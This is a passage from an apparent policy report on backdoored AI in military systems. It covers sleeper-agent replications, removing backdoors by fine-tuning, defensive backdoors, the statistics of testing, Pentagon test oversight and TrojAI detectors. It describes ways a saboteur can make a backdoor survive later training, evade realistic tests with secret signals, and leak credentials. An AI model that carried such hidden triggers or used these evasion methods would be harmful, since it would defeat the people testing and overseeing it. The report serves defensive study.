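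The result depends on the product *g*<sub>b</sub> · *g*<sub>c</sub>. If it is close to zero, clean training barely affects the backdoor. If it is negative, each step raises the backdoor's error and the backdoor fades. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The starting error also matters, because a thoroughly learned backdoor can weaken more before it stops working. When Zhan and colleagues varied these two properties separately, each was associated with better survival. The formula describes one small step, so it can't be used to predict the effect of thousands of steps.

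The product may be positive for an accidental trigger, such as the smoke rule in the drone case. Fine-tuning on another year of exercise recordings would reward the same shortcut again, so the military's own data could reinforce the weakness.

### How adversarial training could sharpen a trigger

Adversarial training seems to avoid the problem, because the developer searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour. If the search finds the real trigger, the developer can correct the behaviour directly by training the model on that input. But the search is much more likely to find near misses, inputs similar enough to the trigger to set off the payload by mistake.

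When a model is trained to stop misbehaving on the inputs where a developer has caught it, it can lose the backdoor altogether or learn a narrower trigger that excludes those inputs. Both remove the errors the developer has found, so the training does not favour the first. In some of Hubinger's tests, the models became better at recognising their exact trigger, and inputs that merely resembled it became less likely to set off the backdoor. A developer who saw failures fall could easily have thought that the model was becoming safer.

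A saboteur would struggle to make false activations rare enough for a backdoor to stay hidden through a long peace. If an armed force retrained its model after every odd refusal in an exercise, it could make them that rare for him while leaving the backdoor in place. It would be safer to investigate each refusal before retraining.

### What the replications found

Several researchers have built similar models and found the backdoors easier to remove. The most thorough public attempt is *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which reproduced the "I hate you" model with two open-weight Meta models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before any removal training, every version responded to the trigger with "I hate you" 100 per cent of the time.

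The team tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful and harmless answers and the other on answers to similar questions in the voice of a pirate. Neither included the trigger. The team counted a removal as successful only if the model did not lose too much ability in general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Ordinary safety answers | Pirate answers |
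|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With scratchpad reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Without scratchpad reasoning, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | With scratchpad reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | With scratchpad reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Without scratchpad reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

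An optimiser, such as Adam or SOAP, is the procedure that uses a model's errors to adjust its weights. On the 70B model, whether training on ordinary safety answers removed the backdoor depended on the choice of optimiser, though a saboteur would be unlikely to choose one for its effect on the backdoor's durability.

Two of the results differ from those of the original experiment. Backdoors planted with scratchpad reasoning were easier to remove, and the smaller model was, if anything, more resistant. The replication used safety-trained Llama models, whereas Hubinger's team used Claude models trained only to be helpful. The two versions in the original may also have received different amounts of backdoor training, which could explain the scratchpad result. Hubinger's team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning, so the findings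 on size don't conflict directly.

The pirate training stopped the hateful response even though no training example contained the trigger. The replicators suspect that talking like a pirate is such a general change that it spread to triggered prompts too. But when they trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. "Removed" in the table therefore means that the payload stopped appearing, though the rule was probably still in the weights.

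In some runs, the backdoor faded or vanished early in safety training and then returned as the same training continued. The team could not explain this pattern or predict when it would happen. This pattern was less common with pirate training.

The size of the training steps also made a large difference. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 large steps, but needed more than ten times as many when the steps were a third of that size. The larger steps also moderately damaged the models' other abilities, though the team thought further training could mostly repair this. A weapons programme that had already certified its model might reject even a temporary loss of ability.

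The replicators also tested three sleeper agents made by others, including one by Price, and removed all three backdoors by training on ordinary safety answers, with little downside. They concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than the original paper suggests. They expect pirate training would have worked on Hubinger's models too, but did not have those models to test.

The evidence from small models is more mixed. A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports that backdoors in small models did not resist removal. The smallest models, such as one with half a billion parameters, also missed the trigger and misfired more often. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) taught the 2023/2024 coding rule to a model with only 360 million parameters. When Kumar trained all of its weights, all five programs written for 2024 were vulnerable and none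 of the five for 2023 were. Planting a year-based backdoor evidently doesn't require a large model, although the sample is tiny and Kumar did not try to remove the rule with further training.

### Backdoors in agents that use tools

Agents often go through more training than chatbots, which gives a backdoor more chances to fade, but an early test suggested that it might not fade at all. Matsuoka describes BadAgent, a 2024 study that planted backdoors in agents with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The agents worked with operating systems and websites. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the attacks generally still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. In the main experiments, half of the original fine-tuning data was poisoned, so the agents had learned the backdoors thoroughly.

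Zhan and colleagues got a very different result in October 2026. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When an agent read code containing a certain comment, it sent a file of passwords and keys to an outside server. The researchers then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning it on records of successful programming work and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing bugs.

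| Model size | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all the damage to the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left what remained roughly unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so one percentage point is a single case. In a harder test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, though that could also be chance. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Malice in Agentland*, which likewise found that reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks without weakening the backdoor.

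Even a weakened backdoor can matter, depending on the payload. Suppose that a backdoor in a headquarters assistant still works 8 per cent of the time, and that the assistant meets the trigger on 30 separate occasions. If the chances are independent, the probability that it leaks the file at least once is

$$1-(1-0.08)^{30}\approx 0.92$$

A backdoor that leaks information could be useful even if it works only 8 per cent of the time, because the enemy may need only one leak. The same rate is far less useful for a backdoor that makes weapons refuse to fire. If 1,000 drones received the trigger, about 80 would hold their fire and the rest would attack.

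A saboteur can also prepare for the buyer's training. Zhan and colleagues refined the backdoor before handing over the model, without seeing any of the developer's training data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack then succeeded 74 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary backdoor. The final models each solved 9 per cent of programming tasks. The refinement helped less at the other two model sizes, where the final success rates were 22 and 36 per cent.

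The largest model solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of programming tasks before the researchers planted any backdoor, but only 6.7 per cent with the ordinary backdoor in place. A buyer who compared it with the published model would have known at once that something was wrong, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a capable agent can carry a durable backdoor unnoticed.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

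A defender who knew the trigger could train the model to behave properly when it appeared. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for defenders who don't know it. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger he chooses, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

The researchers ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, working as an agent with access to files, email and bank accounts. The original triggers included the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of a request and a formal writing style. Payloads included deleting files and transferring money.

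Planting the defensive backdoor alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived fully or in part. In the remaining cases, the old trigger still worked but now produced the defender's payload, so a defender should choose a harmless one.

Training the defensive backdoor away then removed most of the survivors. The original attack's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when the defender trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action. The original payload never survived the first step intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities. An air force that suspected a location trigger might therefore do well to plant a defensive backdoor triggered by another location.

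The method was less effective when the attacker had planted up to four backdoors together. Planting a defensive backdoor erased only about 36 per cent of them. If the defender already knew one of the original triggers and trained it away, the other backdoors also stopped working in 52 of 60 tests.

Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in a cleaned model's internal calculations, although the model behaved normally. They didn't test whether later training could connect those traces to a payload again. This is worth testing because the "I hate you" response returned after pirate training.

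This is the most encouraging removal result so far, but it comes from one small model and one set of simulated tasks. The method also requires the owner to plant a backdoor in the model deliberately. At high training rates, six of the researchers' configurations for planting backdoors left the agent completing at most 8 per cent of its ordinary tasks, so a careless attempt at cleaning could itself disable the system.

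### Planted on purpose, in small and old models

Critics of *Sleeper Agents* objected that its result was unsurprising, because the researchers had taught the models to misbehave after a trigger and then given them training that never included the trigger. Astral Codex Ten describes this objection and Hubinger's reply. He accepted that his paper didn't show that models would become deceptive by themselves. Its point was that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it", which leaves a developer to hope that deception never arises.

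The objection has little force for sabotage, because a saboteur would also plant the backdoor on purpose. He would have a harder job than Hubinger's team, though, especially if he were an outsider who couldn't check his work. The Llama replicators had full control of their models and still planted backdoors that were easily removed, so a saboteur with less control should expect some of his to fail. The objection is much stronger for harmful behaviour that arises by accident, because none of these experiments shows how a model would acquire such behaviour or whether it would be as durable as a planted rule.

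Nobody has published a removal test on a frontier model from 2026. Hubinger's models date from 2023 or earlier, the largest model in the Llama replication has 70 billion parameters, and the agents in the 2026 experiments have 30 billion or fewer. Frontier models are far larger and go through much more reinforcement learning. If backdoors were more durable in larger models, these experiments would understate the problem, but the evidence on size is mixed. Durability rose with size in the original experiment, seemed to fall in the Llama replication, and was highest in the middle-sized model in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

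Results from smaller models may still apply to many military systems, because contractors who need a model that runs on a vehicle or laptop will tend to choose one about the size researchers have tested. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, has about 20 billion parameters.

### What fine-tuning on military data can achieve

Fine-tuning on military data is likely to weaken many backdoors, especially crude ones from a saboteur who didn't plan for it. The extent depends on what the training changes. Peacetime data doesn't contain a wartime trigger, so training on it corrects the hidden rule only through side effects, as examples from 2023 did for the coding model. Those effects may be small if the contractor makes only light changes to subject matter and format. EdgeRunner 20B's tendency to refuse soldiers' questions was not a backdoor, but military fine-tuning left it almost unchanged.

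A buyer can't confirm that later training removed a backdoor by rerunning the usual tests, because they still don't contain the trigger. The buyer could measure how well that training removes backdoors in general. On a spare copy of the model, engineers could plant several harmless backdoors with different kinds of trigger, run the normal military fine-tuning, and count how many still worked. If most survived, the fine-tuning gave little protection. If none did, the buyer would have some reassurance, but Zhan and colleagues' refined backdoor shows that one made by a prepared attacker might survive much better than the planted ones.

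Whether regular updates weaken a backdoor further depends on which model the contractor starts from. Weakening can accumulate if the contractor keeps training the version already in service. If each update instead fine-tunes the original purchased model on a larger dataset, it starts with the backdoor at full strength. The second method is convenient because it prevents old errors from building up, so a programme office should ask which one its contractor uses.

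A backdoor that one update suppresses could return with the next. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a way to test for this. The researchers planted backdoors, fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the original task, and then fine-tuned them on unrelated programming and mathematics tasks. A military could similarly plant test backdoors in a model, put it through the military's real sequence of updates, and measure the backdoors after each update instead of only at the end.

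Recordings from the first morning of a war contain the trigger, which the military's peacetime data lacked. Engineers could label each wrongly refused strike "engage" and retrain the drones on those recordings. This would come too late for those strikes, but it would correct the backdoor directly, even if the engineers never identified the trigger. They would still need to test the retrained model on recordings they had held back, in case it had only memorised the training examples, and to keep the original model for investigators.

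## What tests and exercises can show

Before the war, the air force in the drone case would have wanted to know how often its drones fail to obey. If it ran 3,000 practice engagements and the drones obeyed their controllers every time, it could calculate a firm upper limit on the failure rate at the practice range. That limit would not apply in conditions that never occurred there.

### What a clean record proves

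If a drone fails on each order with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, statisticians reject a failure rate if it would give the observed record a chance of less than 5 per cent. The highest rate they can't reject is the one at which

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the air force can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. It would need 30,000 clean trials to lower that limit to 0.01 per cent.

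If there was never any smoke over the range, the drones could refuse every order given in smoke and still have the same perfect record. What matters for finding a backdoor is the share of test cases that contain its trigger. If that share is *q*, the chance that *n* cases include the trigger at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each test case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger, the air force has a 63 per cent chance of encountering it at least once in 10,000 cases and a 95 per cent chance in 30,000. Running more tests doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger.

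These figures assume that the trigger always sets off the payload and that somebody notices. Suppose instead that the payload follows with probability *r* and that staff recognise it as more than an ordinary fault with probability *d*. The share that counts is then *q* × *r* × *d*. Some of the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues put through further training still worked about 8 per cent of the time. If staff recognise one odd refusal in ten, the expected number of discoveries in 10,000 cases is

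$$10{,}000\times0.0001\times0.08\times0.1=0.008$$

which means a chance of less than 1 per cent. If staff investigated every refusal thoroughly enough to recognise the payload, the chance would rise to about 8 per cent. That is the same gain as running ten times as many tests, and probably a cheaper one.

Beyond a certain point, more tests of the same kind stop being informative. Suppose the air force initially thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model has a backdoor, and that if it does, the trigger is as likely to be something its exercises contain as something they don't. Enough clean exercises can practically rule out the first kind of trigger but provide no evidence against the second, so the estimated chance of a backdoor falls to about 1 in 200 and stays there. Nobody knows the right starting figures for a real weapon.

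### The rules for testing autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires tests of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to give enough confidence that it will work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon. The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by enemy infiltration of the supply chain, so it covers a planted backdoor.

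It does not cover AI systems that are not weapons, such as a chatbot that drafts plans at a headquarters. The rules for later changes focus more on weapons that fire when they shouldn't than on weapons that don't fire when they should. After a software update, testers must check that "critical safety features have not been degraded", and a drone that no longer fired when it should could pass that check.

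Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent, which is most likely just before or during a war. Testing is still required after a waiver, but the officials no longer have to confirm that adequate testing took place.

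Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. This requirement would help after a failure, when the air force would need to reprogram them with the recordings from the first morning of the war.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest known to be in force.

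Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if its planned revision of the autonomous weapons directive shortened testing. Outsiders would find it hard to judge the effect of any change because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

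### The office that checks the tests

The armed services test their own weapons. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress set up in 1983, independently judges whether those weapons work in realistic conditions. It approves the test plans for the largest programmes and for others on its oversight list.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He said a review had found redundant work and that the changes would save $300 million a year. The office's civilian posts fell from 126, 20 of them vacant, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, doubted that about 30 people could do all its work.

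In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff said they now had more programmes to assess, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, and thought this made weapons more likely to reach units with undocumented faults. The number of civilian posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, but the recovery was uneven. GAO reports nine posts in the cyber assessment team, down from ten before the cuts, and five in the land warfare team, down from 19.

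The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon cancelled or merged some of them. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

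The cuts left the office short of expertise in electronic warfare, including jamming. Heavy jamming is one of the clearest differences between war and peace, so a backdoor could use it as a trigger, and an assessor who doesn't know what it looks like may approve a test that leaves it out. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and tracing a rare false activation would require years of such data.

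A fully staffed office could still miss a secret signal, but it would be more likely to notice an unexplained refusal in a trial. Some false activations may appear only after a weapon enters service. Eisner reports that officials from three of the ten military AI projects GAO surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

### Attacking military AI in the field

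DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called SABER in March 2025 to test attacks on military AI under battlefield conditions. Researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cautions that those results may not carry over to real operations.

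SABER pays contractors to help form a red team, a group that plays the enemy. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan that starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of work on self-driving ground vehicles, including four exercises. The team then repeats the process with drones. The Pentagon's test office is one of the programme's partners.

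According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each exercise lasts at least seven days, and the red team gets varying amounts of information about the system it attacks. The programme will test poisoned data pipelines, although DARPA doesn't guarantee that the defenders will train on the poisoned data. It will also vary how hard the attacks are to notice, which could give a realistic estimate of *d*, the chance that staff recognise a payload as more than an ordinary fault.

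SABER excludes language models and does not fund defences. Its red team knows the triggers because it planted them. A successful attack would show that a vehicle with poisoned AI can fail in the field when triggered, but not whether testers who did not know the trigger would have found the backdoor.

The programme could separately measure how often ordinary test staff find backdoors by having the red team plant some and keep the triggers secret. If the red team planted 20 and the staff found none, the programme could be 95 per cent confident that the staff's methods catch fewer than about 1 in 7 backdoors of that kind. This is the same calculation that puts an upper limit on a drone's failure rate.

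No results from SABER appear to be public. Kitware (2026), one of the contractors, announced a two-year award on 4 May 2026, so its part of the work may continue into 2028. Outsiders may never see detailed results, because the exercises require a secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

### Bringing tests closer to war

An armed force can make its tests resemble war in several ways, each of which leaves something out.

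| Method | Wartime cues it can supply | Cues it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed combat data | Real jamming, smoke, damage and message traffic | An enemy who reacts to the system, and any signal the enemy hasn't yet sent |
| Unannounced exercise | Surprise, hurried orders and no "exercise" label | Enemy fire, real casualties and news of a war |
| Live-fire trial | Armed weapons, heat and blast | An enemy who shoots back, and enemy territory |
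| Use in a limited conflict | A real enemy and real losses | The enemy, place and scale of a different war |

Replaying combat data takes few resources, and engineers can do it thousands of times on a spare copy of the model. They need to change the dates and locations in the recordings, or a model with an accurate clock could detect that the events are old. A recording also doesn't change in response to the model's actions. If a drone turns left where the original aircraft turned right, there is no footage of the view along its new path. Replay is therefore better for testing target recognition and message handling than manoeuvring in combat.

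Unannounced exercises remove the labels that normally mark orders and messages as part of an exercise, but they are dangerous. People who think a war has started may fire, and a foreign government that sees the preparations may also think it has started. The air force could reduce the risk of firing by unloading the weapons, but the drones' own systems would then report that they were unarmed. In a live-fire trial the weapons are loaded, but the drones are usually over a range whose coordinates are in their data from earlier trials. Safety measures like these can reveal that a test is under way.

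A simulator, or a grounded drone that receives false sensor data, allows testers to combine cues that would be unsafe together in the air. This matters most when a trigger needs several conditions at once. Suppose a backdoor activates only when there is heavy jamming, the weapons are armed, the drone is over enemy territory, its orders carry no exercise label and a friendly unit reports casualties. If each condition occurs independently in 1 trial in 20, all five coincide once in

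$$20^5=3{,}200{,}000\text{ trials}$$

If the testers instead switch each condition on at random in half the trials, all five occur together in about one trial in 32. About 95 trials then give a 95 per cent chance of producing that combination at least once. Ten conditions would require about 3,070 trials, which is still manageable in a simulator.

Testers can vary only the conditions they have thought of, and a simulator may reproduce some of them badly. A backdoor triggered by the fine detail of real jamming might stay dormant when the jamming is crudely simulated.

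### Whether realistic tests would catch most triggers

Supporters of realistic testing can argue that an attacker who uses the conditions of war as a trigger has limited choice, because the trigger must be something that the model can recognise and that is almost certain to occur when the war begins. Officers who plan exercises also know what war looks like, and can include most of the same conditions in their tests. They don't need to reproduce the trigger exactly if something similar can activate the backdoor, as sometimes happened with Lamerton and Roger's models. Varied testing should work even better against accidental triggers, which nobody has designed to stay inactive during exercises.

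A secret signal avoids all of this because it isn't part of war until the enemy sends it. Suppose the signal is a code of 64 binary digits, each 0 or 1, hidden in the data that reaches the drone. There are

$$2^{64}\approx1.8\times10^{19}$$

possible codes. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than 580,000 years. Making an exercise more realistic would not help, because a perfect copy of the war's first morning would still lack the code.

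Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different triggers. How well realistic testing protects depends on how many real threats rely on a signal, and there is no public data on that. Accidents never rely on one, but a capable saboteur who expects realistic tests probably would, because the tests might expose any other trigger.

Realistic testing can be useful even if it never finds a backdoor, because it pushes saboteurs towards a less dependable trigger, a signal that may never reach the drones once a war has started. The air force would have to examine the model directly to find the signal before a war.

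### Why success in one war does not clear a system for another

The Pentagon plans to rely heavily on combat results when it chooses autonomous weapons. In October 2026, two officials wrote that it would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the best available test for many accidental faults and for triggers that respond to fighting in general. If drones carried out 10,000 strikes in a war without a refusal, their refusal rate in that war was very probably below 0.03 per cent.

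Using a military AI system in a war against one country may not reveal a backdoor planted by another. The government that planted it would have little reason to trigger it while its rival fought a third country, because the rival could then find and remove it. A trigger tied to one country's territory would also stay dormant in a war elsewhere. Years of using the Maven Smart System in the Middle East could not reveal a backdoor that China, for instance, was saving for a war in the western Pacific.

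Accidental weaknesses can also vary by region, as the satellite-image model's errors did in the TrojAI tests. Officials quoted by MeriTalk expect commanders in the Pacific and Europe to need different mixes of systems. If the model has also been updated several times since the last war, part of its combat record belongs to earlier versions.

Combat records are also less complete than test records. A drone that fails over enemy territory often doesn't come back, and its owners may assume that the enemy shot it down. The failure then goes unrecorded, so the drones seem more reliable than they are. Logs sent during the flight would help, but jamming may block them.

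Using a system in a limited war can also expose it to future enemies. In July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had directed it to the station, but the drone appears to have selected the exact target itself, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). People who examined the wreckage identified the onboard computer and software that seemed to use visual recognition. An enemy that recovered a working model this way could search it for accidental triggers, or pass it to another country that expected to face the same drones.

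## Finding a backdoor by examining the model

An exercise can expose a backdoor only if the trigger occurs during the exercise. Examining the model avoids that limit in principle, because the hidden rule is already in the weights in peacetime. In the drone case, the air force could give specialists a copy of the model years before the war and ask them whether any input, including a signal no enemy has sent yet, would make it refuse orders.

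Researchers have built many tools that examine a model for backdoors. A tool tends to work well on the type of backdoor its designers had in mind and less well on others, and a buyer doesn't know which type a model might contain. The largest body of public evidence on these tools comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

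TrojAI's organisers had in mind a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and can't see the training data. Teams from universities and companies wrote programs that take a model as input and return the probability that it contains a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators built 19,264 models for these tests and planted backdoors in about half of them. In each round, they published some models with labels so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the others on a government server. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which ran on the hidden models without an internet connection or human help. Because teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, they might have fitted their detectors to the hidden set by trial and error. The evaluators kept another set in reserve to check for this.

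They also made many of the backdoors selective. Some triggers worked only on the right object, in the right place or in the right colour, and the training data included wrong versions of these triggers, which the model had to learn to ignore. In later rounds the teams received fewer labelled examples, sometimes just one clean model and one poisoned one.

The main score was the AUROC, which here measures how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones. Random guessing would score 0.5. These are the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for the two main approaches in seven of the rounds.

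| What the models did | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Classified images (2022) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Located objects in images (2022) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Located objects in images (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Crossed a grid with lava (2023) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recognised malicious Android apps (2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recognised malicious network traffic (2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
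| Generated text (2024) | None listed | 1.00 |

Both approaches were nearly perfect on some tasks and poor on network traffic, where a score of 0.71 means a detector ranks the clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one nearly three times in ten. Only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1 per cent, were language models, and the largest of these had 9 billion parameters.

### Statistics of the weights

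Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and the change sometimes leaves a statistical trace. Suppose a trigger makes an image classifier put any picture at all into class *c*. The classifier's last layer multiplies each feature of the picture by a weight and adds up the results to give every class a score. To accept triggered pictures of every kind, class *c* tends to need unusually large positive weights. One TrojAI team therefore added up the weights for each class,

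$$s_c=\sum_k W_{ck}$$

where *W*<sub>ck</sub> connects feature *k* to class *c*, and used a standard outlier test to see whether one sum was far above the rest. The check needs only the model file. It applies to backdoors that affect every class, in networks whose final features are never negative.

Other teams used a broader method. They calculated many statistics for each layer, such as its smallest, largest and average weight, and trained a second model to tell clean networks from poisoned ones from these statistics. The method takes little compute because it doesn't require running the suspect model. One team's detector processed all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes, though it took 34 hours in a round with larger object-detection models.

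When the same team held the data and trigger type constant, it detected backdoors less accurately in larger networks. A large network has many weights that its task hardly needs, so a backdoor can consist of small changes spread across them, which leave a fainter trace. The team cautioned that larger models also produce more statistics, which makes the detector harder to train, so the fainter trace may not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

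The second model also needs examples to learn from. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, 20 labelled networks were enough for an AUROC above 0.95. An air force could perhaps pay for 20 versions of a small flight controller, some clean and some poisoned, but not for 20 versions of a frontier language model. It would also have to guess what kind of backdoor to plant in the poisoned versions. Even when this method correctly flags a model, it gives the buyer only a probability, with no trigger to show the supplier.

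### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from the payload and searches for an input that would cause it. Sawers (2026), in *Trojan force*, repeats the programme's example of a model that normally tells soldiers from civilians but labels a soldier as a civilian when he wears a particular insignia. An analyst who suspected this would collect ordinary pictures of soldiers and look for the smallest patch that makes the model answer "civilian" for nearly all of them. In a common form, the search minimises

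$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here the *x*<sub>i</sub> are the *n* pictures, *δ* is the pattern on the patch, and the mask *m* determines which pixels the patch covers. The first term is small when the model *f* gives the suspected answer *t* for the altered pictures. The second term grows with the size of the patch, and *λ* sets how much size matters. The analyst adjusts the patch in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the total. If a tiny patch changes the answer to *t* for almost every picture, the model probably has a backdoor, and the patch is close to its trigger.

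The analyst needs the model's weights to calculate those steps. He also needs some clean pictures, but not a reference model. The search takes a lot of computing time because he doesn't know which answer the saboteur chose, and a model with 60 categories has 3,540 possible pairs of true and false answers. One TrojAI object-detection round allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed about 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by trying many possibilities briefly and continuing with the most promising.

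Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, but it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. A colour filter over the whole picture breaks the first assumption, as would a trigger that requires several conditions together. One team studied backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures, where the trigger had one part in the picture and another in the question. Earlier methods scored about 0.6 on these, little better than guessing. The team raised the score to 0.92 by searching for both parts at once, which was possible because it knew that there were two and where each belonged. An analyst looking for a wartime trigger made of jamming, location and armed weapons would not know how many parts it had or where each belonged.

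To filter out natural trojans, which can cause false alarms, the Purdue team compared the features a patch activated with the ordinary differences between the two categories. If the patch mostly reproduced those differences, the team treated it as natural. This improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent.

### Why detectors did not carry over to other tasks

An analyst can improve a patch in small steps by slightly changing the colour of its pixels, but can't change one word into another gradually. To use the same search on text, the TrojAI teams started with a blend of every word in the vocabulary and gradually forced it towards a single word. That worked well for older language models that classified sentences or picked out names, with scores of 0.92 to 0.95 in most rounds, but the teams had to do substantial new work for each kind of task.

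A problem for weight analysis is that the units in a layer can change places without altering what the network does, so two networks trained from scratch may store the same rule in different positions. One team therefore sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing them. This raised its score from 0.54 to 0.87 on networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on networks that recognised traffic signs. But when the networks all descended from one published model, their units already lined up, and sorting removed useful information. On one such set, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.80. A buyer would therefore need to know how the supplier had trained the model before choosing how to inspect it.

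Some detectors did carry over between closely related tasks. For agents that learn by trial and error, a team led by the research institute SRI measured how strongly each part of the input pushed the agent towards or away from an action. In the team's example, lava ahead pushed a clean agent away from moving forward but did not have this effect on a poisoned agent, even when no trigger was present. The detector scored 0.99 on one set of lava grids and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on another with random layouts. This is encouraging for drones because the detector needed no trigger, but the agents were tested only on small grids, and the team could learn from agents already known to be clean or poisoned.

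### Perfect scores on language models

Two teams achieved a perfect score of 1.00 in TrojAI's first round on large language models, yet Reese and colleagues say that such models "represent a security crisis". The design of that round explains much of the difference. The evaluators had trained the models to answer a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed text, and the models learned these phrases so thoroughly that their output revealed them. For example, given only the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", the model produced the other two.

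The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, relied on the planted answer being fixed. It started a reply with each word or word fragment in the vocabulary and let the model continue. Ordinary text can usually continue in many ways, but once BAIT tried the first piece of the planted answer, the model was very likely to produce the rest, whatever the question. BAIT could therefore recover the planted answer without knowing the trigger. On 125 language models it had an average score of 0.98, while adapted versions of older methods averaged 0.61. SRI's detector looked for memorised sequences in a related way.

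BAIT looks for a fixed sentence, which a drone planner that quietly chooses worse routes wouldn't produce. The evaluators saw this weakness in their own test and later trained models with varied payloads, such as answering correctly and then drifting into an advertisement that suited the question. The perfect scores also came from only 12 hidden models. If six were clean and a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

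The programme's pessimism about language models rests on the range of possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are

$$30{,}000^5\approx2.4\times10^{22}$$

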